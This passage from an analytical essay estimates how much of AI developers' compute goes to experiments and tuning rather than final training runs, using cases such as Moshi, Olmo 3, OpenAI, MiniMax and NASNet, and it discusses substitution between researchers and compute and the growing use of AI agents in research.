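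Many cases lie between these. Almost nobody reused the network from Zoph and Le's 2016 search, but the NASNet team reused the search method. Wightman and colleagues tuned their recipes for ResNet-50 alone. The recipes did not help EfficientNet, but anyone who trains a ResNet-50 can use them. Reuse may also come after the accounts are compiled, as when Google used the Evolved Transformer's design for its chatbot Meena.

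Even detailed records do not always separate research from development. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) uses logs of 3,534 training runs to study Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai. It defines research as open-ended experiments with designs and training methods, and development as the more structured tuning that prepares a final run. If the objection is right, only development should count towards the model, but 71% of the compute falls into a single category that covers both architecture design and hyperparameter tuning. Failed runs and debugging took almost 14%, and tests for the paper and for safety took another 11%.

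Total compute for Moshi's language model, a fairly standard design, was about 6.5 times that of the final run, compared with about 40 times for its main speech model, which was much more novel. If 6.5 times is roughly what it takes to tune a familiar design, most of the additional compute for the speech model was research. This is only a guess from one project, and the novel model may also have needed more tuning.

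### How much compute goes to experiments

There was almost no public evidence on the size of E before 2025. Several estimates have appeared since then, but all concern language models or similar systems, and no comparable figures exist for the teams that built the main image classifiers.

| Developer or model | What the estimate covers | Share used in final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion of R&D compute | 9.6% |
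| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million of R&D compute | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million of R&D compute | 12.3% |
| Olmo 3 | 8.34 million GPU-hours | 17.8% |
| Moshi | GPU-hours in Kyutai's logs | Under 4% |

The OpenAI figure comes from documents the company showed investors in September 2024, so it relies partly on projections. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024, $1.8 billion on running its models for users, and $1 billion on research compute "amortized over 'multiple years'". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so that OpenAI had spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024, for a total of $5 billion on training and research. It separately estimated the cost of the final training runs for models such as GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, mainly from their compute and GPU rental prices.

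OpenAI was thus treating research compute as an investment that lasts several years, as national accounts treat research spending. The reported amount depends on how many years the spending is spread over. If the company had used three years, the same $1 billion would imply $3 billion of research compute in 2024, and final runs would account for about 8% of R&D compute.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share of R&D compute spending that went to final training runs at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They expected companies behind the leaders to need fewer experiments, because such companies can copy what already works. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai does not. MiniMax's share depends heavily on an uncertain estimate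 for one video model, without which it would be about 12%.

These figures measure spending, which is not proportional to FLOP. Denain and Wu note that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Experiments therefore probably account for a smaller share of total FLOP than of total spending.

The Olmo 3 figure is a direct measurement, because the Allen Institute for AI, which develops these open language models, recorded the GPU time spent on each stage. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) found in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* that 6.85 million of 8.34 million GPU-hours went to tuning, experiments and failed runs. The total excludes another 4.9 million GPU-hours that the team used on different chips to generate training data.

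Development had taken only about half of the compute in Morrison and colleagues' earlier work on simpler models. They attribute the rise to the number of training stages, since each new stage needs its own tuning. Development took 68.5% of the GPU-hours in pretraining, Olmo 3's first and largest stage, and 97.5% in the stage that mixed in selected data.

A ratio that changes this much can distort an estimate based on final runs. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's final run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, because OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Under a method like Hernandez and Brown's, the smaller final run would count as a gain in algorithmic efficiency. In the two-equation account it is still a gain in A, but the larger experiment budget that helped produce it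 appears in E.

The estimates above cover whole companies or projects and give little information about the compute used to develop any one idea. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 pretraining innovations used in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Where the original papers gave enough detail, it adds up the compute used in the experiments they reported. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible amount, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and could be checked without training a full model. Among the rest, the compute used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year.

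Barnett's total for the transformer is 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, including the comparison runs in the original paper. The chip-time estimate for NASNet's search is about 12 times as large, and the estimate for the 2016 search is nearly 70 times as large. The most useful architecture of the period seems to have needed much less compute than searches that improved image classifiers by a point or two. However, the comparison is biased in the transformer's favor because Barnett could count only published experiments. His figures leave out failed and exploratory runs, while a figure for an automated search includes every poor candidate.

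Reports on newer automated searches are still vague about compute. *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026) describes a system that looks for better models and training methods. One complete run of five parallel searches and their evaluations takes tens of GPU-hours for predicting how long people will watch a video and thousands for language-model pretraining. The paper gives only orders of magnitude, citing policy restrictions. Like NASNet's search, the system tests candidates on smaller amounts of data and fully trains only those that pass. NASNet's search took 48,000 GPU-hours, but on chips from 2016.

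### Researchers, experiments and AI agents

How much the size of E matters for future progress depends on how well researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a firm increases its compute per researcher by σ%. When σ is above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, and researchers can largely replace experiments. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either limits how much the other can contribute.

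Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labor, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first model uses total research compute and gives 2.58. Their second uses the number of experiments a firm can run at close to the size of its largest models, so each experiment needs more compute as models grow. It gives −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of 2.58 means that researchers can easily replace compute, while a σ of zero means that they cannot replace it at all.

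Neither estimate is secure. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that every firm's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Epoch AI's estimate implies that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final runs in 2024. An error in the assumed ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but the Olmo figures suggest that it can change quickly. The assumption is worse for the second model, which is meant to measure how the number of large experiments per firm responds to prices, because it fixes that number. The first model's result also depends on how compute prices are calculated. With a different calculation, its σ falls to 0.89, just below the dividing line of 1.

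The history of architecture search somewhat supports the idea of substitution, because better methods such as weight sharing replaced much of the search compute. The savings were smaller for searches that included large networks, such as ScaleNet's.

AI agents, programs that can write code and run experiments with little supervision, now do some of this work. Cunningham and colleagues collect disclosures from companies and researchers. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by AI systems writing code for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. It did not disclose the share, which could still be small. Anthropic compared the choices its Claude models made in AI research with those of its own researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers in 64% of cases in April 2026, compared with about half for the 2025 models. Both companies were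 reporting on their own products.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured the returns to compute more directly. It had an agent try to speed up training in the NanoGPT contest, and counted the compute used both to run the agent and for its experiments. The agent found its first improvements cheaply, but progress levelled off after it had spent a few thousand dollars. METR estimated from interviews that human contributors' work costs about $2,500 for each 1% speed-up, and returns to human work diminished much more slowly. The agent's results come from a single run on one task.

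An agent that runs a search uses compute both to decide what to try and to run the experiments. A 2016-style search used almost no compute for deciding because the controller was tiny. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much laboratories spend on running AI systems for research, so the compute agents use for deciding is even harder to estimate than the compute used for experiments.

Leaving out experiment compute overstates the return to researchers' effort if that compute has grown, because gains that also required experiments are attributed to researchers alone. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return to research as growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by growth in all research inputs, weighted by their shares of spending. For language models, they take both to have tripled each year, which gives a return of 1, so doubling every input would eventually double efficiency.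 Suppose that researchers and experiments each make up half of the spending and that each tripled. An estimate that included only researchers would imply that doubling the staff doubles efficiency, but doubling the staff alone would raise research effort, and therefore efficiency, only about 1.4-fold. The overstatement is larger the faster experiment compute has grown, and if that compute has shrunk, the return is understated instead. The compute used by a single architecture search for image classifiers fell more than a hundredfold after 2016, but no one has published a total for all the experiments in the field.
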